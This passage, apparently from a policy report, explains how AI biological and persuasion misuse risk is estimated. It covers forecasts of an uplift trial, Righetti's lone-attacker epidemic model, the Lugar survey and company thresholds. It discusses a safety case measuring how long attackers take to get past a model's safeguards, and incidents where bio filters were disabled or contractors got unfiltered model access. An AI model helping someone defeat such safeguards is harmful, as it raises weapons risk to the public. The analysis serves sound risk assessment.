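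Experts had therefore underestimated AI's progress on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Both errors would make sense if experts thought the test and the laboratory work were more alike than they are. Because the errors ran in opposite directions, raising or lowering all expert forecasts would not correct them.

The trial could reveal this error only because the forecasters had recorded their predictions beforehand. METR recommends doing this before other trials too. Otherwise, people who expected a large effect can easily convince themselves afterwards that they never expected much.

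### How the result changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The change was modest given how surprising the result was, but it was sensible because novices' laboratory skills are only one of many things that affect the risk.

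Forecasters also said which results would raise their estimates. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without it, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the novices with AI succeeded. A government could use such answers to decide in advance which results would call for stronger safeguards.

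The median forecast for a repeat in 2026 was that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6 and 7.5 per cent, but the forecasters had all just seen the same result and one another's answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices in 2025, so the 7 per cent forecast may be too low.

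### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts whose opinions he valued. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published the answers of the 85 who replied. He stressed that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". The experts estimated the chances of four kinds of attack:

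| Kind of attack | Median, five years | Mean, five years | Median, ten years | Mean, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of some such attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. He had not asked the experts for a combined figure and did not explain how he got one. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not reproduce his figures from the published answers.

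If the four risks are independent, the five-year medians give a 48 per cent chance of at least one attack (1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75)), and the ten-year medians give 67 per cent. But Lugar warned that the risks were not independent and that nobody should combine them this way. A group able to carry out one kind of attack may be more likely to carry out another, which would make the chance of at least one attack lower than these figures.

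People soon began repeating the figures without the caveats. CBS News reported that the experts had "concluded" that the chance was 50 per cent, and twenty years later Righetti's report still described the figure as the experts' own estimate. A collection of citations from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) includes an argument about defence spending that was based on treating the ten-year averages as the chances of attacks on the United States, even though Lugar's nuclear question was about an attack anywhere in the world.

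Booker and colleagues found that none of the four kinds of attack had happened by 2024. If the combined risk had been 50 per cent in every five-year period, the chance of twenty years without an attack would have been about 6 per cent, so the 50 per cent estimate was probably too high. The evidence against the biological estimates is weaker. The experts' average was 19.7 per cent, and if that had been the risk in every five-year period, there would still have been a 42 per cent chance of twenty years without a biological attack. Booker and colleagues judge the experts' predictions poor and argue that most should have answered below 10 per cent, but that judgement is too harsh for the biological question.

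Their criticism of the survey's design is more convincing. Lugar asked about "major" attacks with "numerous fatalities" but defined neither term. About 12 per cent of the answers about attacks fell between 50 and 59 per cent, roughly three times as many as in either neighbouring range. Many experts had probably written 50 per cent, which people often use to mean "I don't know". Booker and colleagues estimate that the kind of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8 per cent of the variation in the answers. Because Lugar did not collect the experts' reasons, nobody can now find out what explained the rest.

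### Calibration and rare events

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, events they give a 60 per cent chance happen about 60 per cent of the time, and so on. Calibration describes a long series of forecasts, so a single outcome is weak evidence about it. An event with a 20 per cent chance usually doesn't happen, and its absence doesn't make the forecast wrong. Yet in December 2009, Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid.

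Forecasts of very small probabilities are almost impossible to check against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives an attack a one in 1,000 chance and another gives it one in 100. If no attack happens, both seem to have been right. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The first forecaster's penalty is 0.000001 and the second's is 0.0001. Both are tiny compared with the 0.09 penalty for giving a 70 per cent chance to an event that happened.

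Researchers would need about 300 independent questions of this kind, with no attack in any of them, to show at the usual 95 per cent level that a forecast of one in 100 was too high. An epidemic in 2028 would support a forecast of 1.5 per cent over one of 0.3 per cent by five to one, but it would not show which was right, because an epidemic was very unlikely under both.

Researchers can score the same people on more common events instead. *Join our next forecasting round* invites people to predict measures such as case and death counts in current disease outbreaks, which can later be checked against public sources. Success would show that someone understands how diseases spread, but not that they can judge whether anyone will release a pathogen deliberately. A good record of forecasting geopolitical events is also limited evidence of skill at judging rare ones, because someone who can tell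 a 30 per cent chance from a 40 per cent chance may be unable to tell one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

Predicting the results of related experiments is a more relevant test of forecasters. The 15 people who best predicted the Active Site trial and related outcomes gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole panel. This is mild evidence for the lower figure, but ten of the 15 were superforecasters, and skill at predicting a trial may not carry over to predicting what terrorists will do.

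*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tries replacing the human panel with language models, which could update an estimate whenever new evidence arrives. Since nobody can observe the true risk, the researchers check whether the models respond sensibly to evidence, predict quantities that can be verified, and agree with human experts. Agreement with experts is the least reassuring of these checks because the models may have learned the experts' mistakes.

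### What would count as successful AI persuasion?

The main obstacle to a useful forecast about AI persuasion is defining the outcome. Someone will almost certainly use AI in a covert political campaign next year, so forecasting whether that will happen adds nothing. Whether AI changes the result of an election is hard to establish, because nobody can observe the same election without the AI. Even the eight-week experiment with a secretly persuasive chatbot, which had a control group, could not distinguish a one-point shift from chance.

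A forecasting question can be easy to settle but measure the wrong thing. For example, anyone could check whether OpenAI had reported, by the end of 2027, a campaign that it rated 5 or higher for impact, but the answer would depend partly on what the company detected and chose to publish.

Organisers could instead ask for narrower forecasts, such as how far a chatbot will move opinions in a planned experiment, what a campaign will pay per conversation, and how many voters will have these conversations. Researchers could score the opinion forecast soon after the experiment, as Parry and colleagues did with the laboratory trial. The forecast of voter numbers would be much harder to score because the campaigns may go undetected.

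## How are test results turned into a probability of attack?

To turn a trial result into a probability of attack, researchers must also estimate how many people would try, how many of them could get past other obstacles, and whether the virus would spread. Righetti's model, published in 2025 by the research nonprofit GovAI, multiplies these estimates. The estimated chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic is 0.15 per cent a year, rising to about 1 per cent if AI gave people substantial help with laboratory work and planning. Only about a third of the increase comes directly from the laboratory result that defines the scenario. The rest depends on judgements about how AI would affect everyone else and how many more people would try.

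### The six parameters

The model covers only attacks in which an individual, or a group of up to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It excludes states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

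The first parameter is the number of people with enough money to equip a laboratory. The model divides them into biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" here), and everyone else. For each group, it estimates the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles and the police. It then estimates how many of the people who remain would try in a given year. The table shows the central values, with those for the AI scenario in brackets where they differ.

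| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus | 20% (40%) | 1% (11%) | 0.05% (1%) |
| Share of those who would get past other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Number who would try each year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 (0.06) | 0.01 (0.02) |

For all three groups, the last two parameters are a 20 per cent chance that an attack causes an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does.

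For the biologists, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 gives 19,500 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make about 0.006 attempts a year, or one every 170 years. A fifth of those would cause an epidemic, so the chance of one is about 0.12 per cent a year. The same calculation gives about 0.03 per cent for science graduates and 0.005 per cent for everyone else. Biologists therefore account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, even though graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one.

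### Where the numbers come from

The estimate of the number of people is the best supported. Righetti started from US records of how many people earn each kind of degree, adjusted for age and wealth, and scaled the result up to the whole world. This gave about 100,000 biologists, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

Laboratory success was much harder to estimate because, when Righetti wrote the report, no public experiment seemed to have tested how well novices do the laboratory work. A panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 55 to 75 per cent for highly skilled people and 0 to 5 per cent for novices. A larger survey implied about 11 per cent for biologists and 1 per cent for graduates.

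The estimated probability of an attack depends on how long people keep trying. Evidence from bomb plots, other terrorist preparations and the survey suggested that about a third of those who put in one month would last three months, and 8 per cent would last a year. Gym memberships and New Year's resolutions served as a rough check. In the survey, the median estimate of a graduate's chance of success was 0.8 per cent after three months and 7 per cent after twelve. Most of the predicted successes therefore came from the few who would work for at least six months. To make a large difference, AI would have to help people succeed before they normally give up.

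For the other obstacles, Righetti looked at how often comparable plans succeed. Terrorists who tried to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon succeeded in 263 of 581 recorded attempts, but individuals succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Righetti used the success rate of plots against US presidents as a lower bound and that of sophisticated heists as an upper bound. Anyone who could already make a virus is probably unusually capable, so Righetti used judgement to adjust the estimates upwards. Righetti's text gives 50 per cent for graduates after this adjustment, but the calculation uses 26 per cent. If the calculation used 50 per cent for both graduates and other people, the estimate for the AI scenario would be close to 2 per cent a year.

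The evidence is weakest on how many people would attempt an attack. About two past attackers in 30 years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they had been able to make one, which suggests 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Known plots to kill US presidents are about ten times as common. Survey answers ran as high as 100 per million, but Righetti suspected this was partly because people misread the question.

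The estimated chance of an epidemic comes largely from private conversations with experts, and the estimated death toll comes from the history of natural epidemics. A few enormous outbreaks dominate the average death toll in that history. Leaving out outbreaks that killed more than 100 million people cuts most estimates of the average from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million.

### What changes in the AI scenario

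The scenario assumes two results that nobody has yet obtained. In one trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months from 1 to 11 per cent. In another, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of judges rates 7 out of 9 on average. RAND's teams with only internet access scored about 3.5 on the same scale.

Righetti then changes several other parameters, assuming that an AI able to teach graduates would also help biologists and other people, and that more people would try if success were easier. The effect of each change can be worked out from the central values:

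| Change, added to those above it | Chance of an epidemic each year |
|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' success doubles to 40% | 0.58% |
| Other people's success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The published estimate is 1.05 per cent. Science graduates now account for about 60 per cent of the risk.

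The planning help is half of the scenario's definition, but it doesn't directly affect these numbers, though it may change how many people try. AI would help people get past the other obstacles, but it would also bring less capable people to that stage, and Righetti assumes that the two effects cancel out.

In another scenario, AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3 per cent, but deaths rise much more because the average epidemic is four times as deadly.

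### Why the published figures don't multiply

Multiplying the rounded figures in Righetti's summary table gives the wrong totals, such as about 152,000 capable people instead of the reported 89,000. One row is also mislabelled as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". According to the parameter section, its figures are the shares who would succeed.

The mismatch arises mainly because the published totals come from a simulation. Each parameter has a range that Righetti considers 90 per cent likely to contain the true value. A computer picks a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. The headline figure is the median result, and the range around it contains the middle 90 per cent.

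Unlike ordinary averages, the medians for separate groups don't generally add up to the median for the total. For example, the median chance of an attack is 0.35 per cent a year for biologists, 0.1 per cent for graduates and 0.05 per cent for other people. These add up to 0.5 per cent, but the median for all three groups together is about 1 per cent, because in many runs at least one group's figure is unusually high.

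The same thing happens with deaths. A 0.15 per cent chance of 2.5 million deaths would average 3,750 deaths a year, but the report gives 2,000. The range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, and its middle value is closer to 1 million than to the average of 2.5 million.

| | Without advanced AI | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
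| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

The figures in the bottom row are medians, although Righetti calls them expected deaths, a term that normally means the average. If the results are as lopsided as the ranges suggest, the averages are about four times as high, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without advanced AI and 58,000 with it. The average is usually the better guide to how much prevention is worth.

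The two estimates of the chance of an epidemic share most of the same uncertainties, so the overlap between their ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If people in every group were ten times less likely to try than Righetti thinks, both estimates would fall tenfold and AI would still multiply the risk by about seven. An error that affects only one group could change that multiple. If biologists alone were ten times more likely to try, AI would less than triple the risk, because the risk without AI would already be much higher.

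### Which assumption matters most?

One way to test a model is to change one parameter at a time. In the table, each parameter moves from the bottom to the top of its published range for all three groups at once, while the others stay at their central values for the case without AI.

| Parameter | Resulting chance of an epidemic each year | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0.05% to 0.38% | Official statistics |
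| Laboratory success | 0.03% to 0.44% | Expert opinion |
| Getting past other obstacles | 0.09% to 0.28% | Records of terrorism and crime, adjusted by judgement |
| Number who try | 0.02% to 1.6% | A few past cases and judgement |
| Chance of an epidemic after an attack | 0.08% to 0.31% | Expert opinion |

The number of people who try matters most, changing the result by a factor of 100. Laboratory success, which researchers spend years trying to measure, changes it by a factor of about 13. The number of deaths per epidemic doesn't affect the probability of an epidemic, but it changes the expected harm by another factor of 100.

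Changing two parameters together can have a much larger effect than changing either alone. When Righetti raised only graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10 per cent, modelled deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When Righetti raised only their rate of attempts, to one per million, deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, deaths exceeded 100,000. An AI system that made an attack both easier and more appealing could have this combined effect.

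None of the original values came from an experiment on the task itself. Trials can now improve the estimate of laboratory success, and tests of suppliers' defences could improve the estimates for other obstacles. No ethical experiment can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic, though security agencies may have better records than the public does.

### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it and asked them to give a range for every parameter, then an overall estimate that could differ from the model's result.

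Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1 per cent a year without advanced AI (range 0.01 to 1 per cent) and 0.6 per cent in the AI scenario (0.1 to 3.3 per cent). Their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The six specialists alone thought the number of capable people would rise from 75,000 to 350,000, far fewer than the 981,000 in Righetti's estimate.

The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures and reasoning, which weakens the support that their similar medians give those figures. Reviewers also disagreed so much that some of their ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. Some thought a technical education made people less likely to become terrorists, while others thought it made them more likely. One did not believe AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all, and another expected it to have a stronger effect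 than most people did.

### Has any trial found a ten-point gain?

Results from the Active Site trial, the closest real experiment, were compatible with a gain of up to about seven percentage points, so a ten-point gain from mid-2025 AI models looks unlikely. In the risk model, each point gained by science graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the annual risk if nothing else changes, so a seven-point gain would raise that risk from 0.15 to about 0.37 per cent.

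This comparison is rough. Active Site's participants worked on separate tasks for eight weeks in a laboratory supplied to them, while Righetti's imagined graduates have three months and $100,000 to complete the whole process, and must choose and buy many of their own materials. Newer models may also help more than those in the trial did.

Even the trial that defines the scenario, with 100 participants, might be too small to detect the effect. If half of them had AI and the true success rates were 1 per cent without it and 11 per cent with it, the difference would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. Righetti avoids this problem by asking readers to assume that another group has replicated the finding, but a government waiting for a real trial could not make that assumption.

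The evidence on planning also doesn't fully support the scenario. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a large Amazon study in which people with limited scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. They sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks.

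### Two other ways to connect tests with risk

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to turn benchmark scores directly into probabilities. They studied one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that already has access to a large company's systems must create and install working malware. Forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 per cent.

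The researchers chose five cybersecurity benchmark tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that were the hardest task their AI system could solve. Their estimates implied a chance of 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

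This makes a benchmark score easier to interpret, but the probabilities are still expert opinions. Only seven experts answered every question, they had 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers excluded two people who misunderstood what they were estimating. Each figure also covers only one step of an attack, so it isn't the probability that the whole attack succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends the idea to nine complete attack models and combines the estimates by simulation. Such models can have tens of parameters, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has experts estimate each one at five levels of AI capability.

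Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from a different test, which measures how long people take to get past a model's safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Theirs calculates annual risk as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after time *t*. The integral averages the chance of success over people who give up at different times. AI's contribution is the risk with the AI system minus the risk without it.

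Safeguards reduce this risk by delaying attackers, some of whom give up before they finish. Suppose an attacker needs three months with an unrestricted model, and two more if they must first get past safeguards. On Righetti's estimates, about 32 per cent of attackers who put in a month would last three months, and about 19 per cent would last five. The safeguards would stop about four in ten of those who would have lasted three months, though a persistent attacker could still get past the safeguards.

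Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if someone completely defeated the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the company's limit because attacks take time to prepare, so a company that could respond within one month would have time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, whereas an increase in attempts accounts for nearly half of the added risk in Righetti's scenario. The argument also doesn't apply to downloadable models.

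### Can anyone put numbers on terrorism?

Engineers developed numerical risk assessment for systems such as nuclear power plants, whose parts fail by accident. But terrorists choose their targets and methods, and change them when defences improve. If more suppliers screened their orders, an attacker might find one that didn't, or use a bomb instead. Halving one probability in the model might therefore reduce the real risk by much less than half, or by more than half if attackers gave up. Righetti acknowledges a long debate about whether such methods suit terrorism at all, including a paper titled *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis*.

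A modeller can let the parameters affect one another. Righetti does this to a limited extent by assuming that more people will try when success becomes easier, and suggests that later models could link the two formally. But there is little evidence of how strong the link is. One reviewer considered raising the number of attempts in the AI scenario but decided this was too speculative.

Past attempts may also be a poor guide to how many people will try an attack, because terrorism comes in waves and public records are incomplete. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people seeking one toxin in the United States was more than 30 times the public count. Analysts using similar models have reached opposite conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

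Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also make the final probability too low. People often judge each step separately, forgetting that anyone who has passed the earlier ones is likely to be skilled and determined. Righetti warned reviewers about this and asked for an overall estimate partly to correct for it.

Supporters of these models reply that governments and companies have to make decisions anyway, and that people who use a vague phrase such as "serious risk" are making the same guesses without stating them. With a simple model, someone who disagrees can find the number they dispute, change it and see how much the result changes. That is a good reason to build the model, but 0.15 per cent is still an estimate rather than a measurement. Many specialists recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach that combines numbers with a written account of the threat.

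### What would a persuasion model need?

An equivalent model for persuasion would estimate how many campaigns people will run, how many people each campaign will reach, how much it will change the opinion or vote of the average person it reaches, and how much of that change will last until it matters. It would also have to subtract what the same campaigns would have achieved without AI.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a covert campaign in which 100,000 voters talk to a chatbot before an election, and that 5 per cent of them switch from the rival to the campaign's preferred candidate and vote that way. Those 5,000 voters would change the margin by 10,000 votes. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the preferred candidate would otherwise have lost by less than 10,000 votes, the chance that the campaign happens and changes the winner is 0.2 × 0.01, or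 0.2 per cent.

Researchers have measured the effects of persuasion, and how long they last, much better in experiments than anyone has measured those of biological attacks. The number of persuasion campaigns and the size of their real audiences are much less certain, because investigators find only some of the campaigns.

Chen and colleagues made the closest published attempt at such a model by combining the cost of reaching voters with the effect of the message. They concluded that chatbots probably did not pose a substantial threat to democracy in 2025, because ordinary campaigns could reach large audiences much more easily. They calculated the cost of persuading a voter but did not estimate the probability that someone would run a campaign or that it would succeed.

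*IO Factory* (2026) simulates whole campaigns instead. Each run has 10,000 artificial citizens on a social media platform, with or without 1,000 artificial propagandists, and the researchers compare what citizens see and how their views change. This could help researchers study how messages spread and how the effects of repeated exposure add up. It can't yet be used to estimate the effect per person, because the researchers set the rules for how persuasive the messages are and how much citizens trust them. In one set of runs, about 90 per cent of the exposures that the simulator processed changed a citizen's view, whereas eight weeks of hidden messages from a chatbot had hardly any effect on real voters.

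## What can policymakers conclude from each kind of evidence?

An inconclusive trial can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Suppose a trial finds no significant difference between novices with and without AI, but is too small to rule out that AI doubles their chance of success. A government that requires proof of danger before it acts will let the company release the model as it is, while one that requires proof of safety before release will make the company add safeguards or wait. More argument about the trial won't resolve this difference, because the two governments may already agree on what it found.

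### Weighing a safeguard against a small chance of disaster

It is usually better to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes than to apply either rule strictly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a filter on biology questions would cost society $300 million a year, mostly in lost research. An epidemic would do $10 trillion of damage. If the model really helps attackers, it raises the chance of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points a year, and the filter would prevent half of that increase. After the inconclusive trial, officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that the model helps. The expected benefit of the filter is

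0.20 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $10 trillion = $1 billion a year

The filter is worth more than three times its cost, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that it prevents nothing. It would still cover its cost if the chance that the model helps were only 6 per cent. Waiting for a statistically significant result would therefore be an expensive mistake for an official.

Requiring proof of safety can also be a mistake. If the filter also delayed vaccines and cost $3 billion a year, it would be worth having only if the chance that the model helps attackers were above 60 per cent. If attackers could easily switch to a downloadable model, and the filter therefore prevented 5 per cent of the added risk instead of half, its benefit would fall to $100 million, a third of its original cost.

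The 0.1 percentage point figure is the weakest number in this calculation because no trial can measure it. If the true figure were ten times smaller, the filter would no longer be worth $300 million. Officials should check whether their decision would still hold if the figure were wrong by a factor of ten, since models such as Righetti's have ranges at least that wide.

It often makes sense to start with strict safeguards and loosen them when better evidence is available, because a company can relax a filter later but can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

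Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filter affected people who only wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results, but waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter, which reduced the number of queries sent to the less capable model by about 85 per cent in its tests. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic did not estimate the value of the blocked research, which makes it hard to judge whether the filter was too strict.

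### How evidence changed Anthropic's decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it called a precaution. It did not have proof that the model was dangerous, but test scores had risen enough that it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic scientific training make weapons.

The first chemical and biological threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic has never established that a model crosses this threshold. In September 2026, it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 crossed it, but treated the model as if it did.

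Once a company has decided to apply safeguards, more tests of what the model can do may not change what the company does. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. Policymakers then need evidence of how well the safeguards work, which a trial run without them cannot provide.

In February 2026, the first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". By August, the company had raised its estimate of the February risk to low. It made the correction because it had found a gap in its own safeguards, not because of a benchmark or trial.

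Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological filters did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them did not screen workers well enough to keep out even an unsophisticated attacker.

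Anthropic then had a model search every message people sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but concluded that there were now more likely to be other gaps it didn't know about.

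A company that has overlooked a fault for eleven months should be less confident that it has found all the others. In a separate incident, a few contractors got unauthorised access to several models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Capability tests alone don't reveal failures like these, so policymakers should also ask companies for records of when safeguards stopped working, for how long, and how the company found out.

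### What does "low" mean?

The August report does not strictly define "low" or "very low", according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For new kinds of weapons, thezvi summarises the report as giving a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given well-resourced threat actor attempts to develop one, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

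For a single threat actor, multiplying the three ranges gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The overall estimates are ten times as high at both ends, which would be consistent with about ten such actors. If there were 30, the overall estimates would be three times as high.

A minister deciding how much to spend on vaccines needs the numbers, however rough, because calling the risk "low" hides the fact that the highest overall estimate is 400 times the lowest. The blogger thezvi argues that even a 2 per cent chance per decade of something worse than COVID-19 would make prevention extremely important. He also thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance that a finished weapon escapes by accident.

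### A threshold that moved

Anthropic's second threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as COVID-19's. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors develop such weapons. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about.

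In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, though this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, which might have been enough to cross the threshold under the old wording.

The change is defensible because almost any good research assistant helps a well-funded team to some extent, so the old threshold may have been too easy to cross. Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5's help with sensitive biology even though it judged that the model had not crossed the new threshold. But thezvi objects that a commitment is only useful if a company keeps it even when that seems unnecessary, because companies in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to disregard a threshold. Independent approval of such changes would make it easier to tell whether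 a company is correcting a flawed threshold or making an excuse to release a model.

The decision about the second threshold also depends heavily on individual judgement. When three chemists tested Mythos 5.1, for example, two thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of zero. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted how heavily the conclusion relied on human-run rather than automated tests. Automated tests would be easier for outsiders to repeat, but they measure narrower skills.

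Anthropic therefore treats uncertainty differently at its two thresholds. At the first, doubt about a model's abilities is a reason to assume the model is dangerous. At the second, the company has concluded that models fall short, despite growing doubt, but has added some of the safeguards anyway.

### How OpenAI and Google set their thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar first threshold. A model reaches "High" capability if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that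 the model could help a novice cause severe harm. For newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, the published evidence comes largely from benchmarks, several of which are close to saturation.

The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google also sets a lower alert level, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches the threshold. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

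All three companies have therefore acted before they had proof of danger. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they use similar tests and often the same contractors.

OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's second threshold uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI of 2023. A fixed date keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, which can happen when each model is compared only with the last. But it can exaggerate what a company adds to the risk today, when an attacker could use a competitor's model instead. Anthropic's policy allows the company to argue that its model adds less risk for this reason, but its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on that argument.

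### Why persuasion gets different treatment

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through rules on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Anthropic's policy has no persuasion threshold either. Anthropic addresses risks it considers less than catastrophic through its usage policy and other research.

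Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It applies to models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google said the threshold built on its research into how AI manipulates people, and described its approach as exploratory. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its manipulation category focuses on attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

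OpenAI based its decision on how severe the harm could be, so the decision doesn't show that misuse for persuasion is unlikely. Covert persuasion campaigns already use AI. A company can still reasonably reserve its strictest safeguards for biological weapons.

A threshold for persuasion would be hard to set, because developers cannot test before release how many people a campaign will reach. A rule based on how persuasive a model is in laboratory experiments could restrict a model that does little harm and allow a less persuasive one that a state broadcaster uses every day. It makes more sense to require companies and platforms to report the campaigns they find and share data with investigators.

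### What the law requires

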